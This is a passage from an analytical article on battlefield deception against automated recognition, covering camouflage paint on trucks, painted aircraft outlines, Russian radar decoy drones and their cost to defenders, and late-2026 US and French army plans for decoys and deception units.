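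There are no public hit rates or detection rates for painted and unpainted trucks. Strike videos can't replace them, because trucks that the software never flagged don't appear in the videos. A video of a burning striped truck shows that the paint sometimes fails, but such videos would exist even if the paint halved losses. A useful comparison would need the number of painted and plain trucks on the same roads at the same times, and how many of each were hit. Only the two armies can collect those figures.

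### Decoys and what they cost the other side

Paint and tyres are meant to make a recognition system miss a real target (a false negative), while a decoy is meant to make it detect a target that isn't there (a false positive). A decoy is a physical insertion, and a good one is a forged input because it looks like a target to people too.

Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. RFE/RL does not report any missile hitting one. A flat outline is most convincing from directly overhead. It has no height and casts no shadow, so a sensor that measures depth would expose it, and a second photograph from a lower angle might too.

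The best cost figures are for aerial decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which strengthens its radar echo until it resembles that of a Shahed attack drone. According to media reports, about half of the drones in Russian swarms are decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

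Suppose a swarm has 100 drones, half of them decoys, and the defenders fire one interceptor at each. If they use missiles that cost $500,000 each, they spend $25 million on decoys that together cost Russia at most $500,000. If they use Ukraine's Sting interceptor drones, at $2,500 each, they spend $125,000 on the decoys, which may be less than the decoys cost. Maurin links Ukraine's cheap interceptors to the imbalance between missile and decoy costs, but does not count the interceptors that Ukraine has fired at decoys.

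These drones are built to fool radar, so they provide no direct evidence about image recognition. It is also hard to tell whether software or people made the mistake, since an air-defence crew and its computer work from the same radar echo. Maurin, who served at a command post in Pokrovsk and now runs a decoy company, wants deception to target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. But he calls its effect on automated classifiers a proposal and "not an observed result". He adds that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake.

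The deception he did observe worked on people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench whose status the Ukrainians did not know. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their response revealed that they held it.

In 2025, AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0* reported on a speaker at a conference in Augusta, Georgia, who said a deception had hidden a command post's location and led the enemy to spend 40% of its "resources or ammunition" on a medical post instead. This was presumably an exercise, but if the medical post was real, the deception also put the wounded in danger. The decoy transmitters cost about $100 each and imitate radio signals, so this result doesn't concern cameras either.

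### Army plans in late 2026

Armies have started to plan for deception on a larger scale. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October by its vice chief of staff, starts from the problem that constant observation makes concealment and surprise increasingly difficult. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the same month that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the army's new concept of operations. Drones suit this work because they can carry false signals to places where there are no units, and no one dies when one is lost.

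The Pentagon has also asked companies for decoy mobile phones with AI-generated "personalities" that would imitate real people and fool enemy AI, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*. A program could easily dismiss a phone that never moves or calls anyone. This is a request for proposals, so there is no device to evaluate yet.

During an exercise in the Pacific, an American brigade combined physical decoys with radio transmitters to imitate its command post, according to one of its officers in Small Wars Journal (2026). He argues that army doctrine covers deception by brigades and larger formations but leaves a gap for smaller units. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* proposes permanent deception units, modelled on the "ghost armies" of the past. The French Army is also interested in misleading an enemy that can see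 almost everything, according to Ruitenberg's *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* (2026).

Most of these plans involve radio signals as well as appearances. An enemy that compares several sensors could dismiss an inflatable tank that gives off no heat and sits in an area without radio traffic. Adding a heater and a transmitter makes the decoy more convincing to people and to software, but also reduces its cost advantage. Maurin judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than it cost to make, and whether the deception gives the army that used it more freedom to act.
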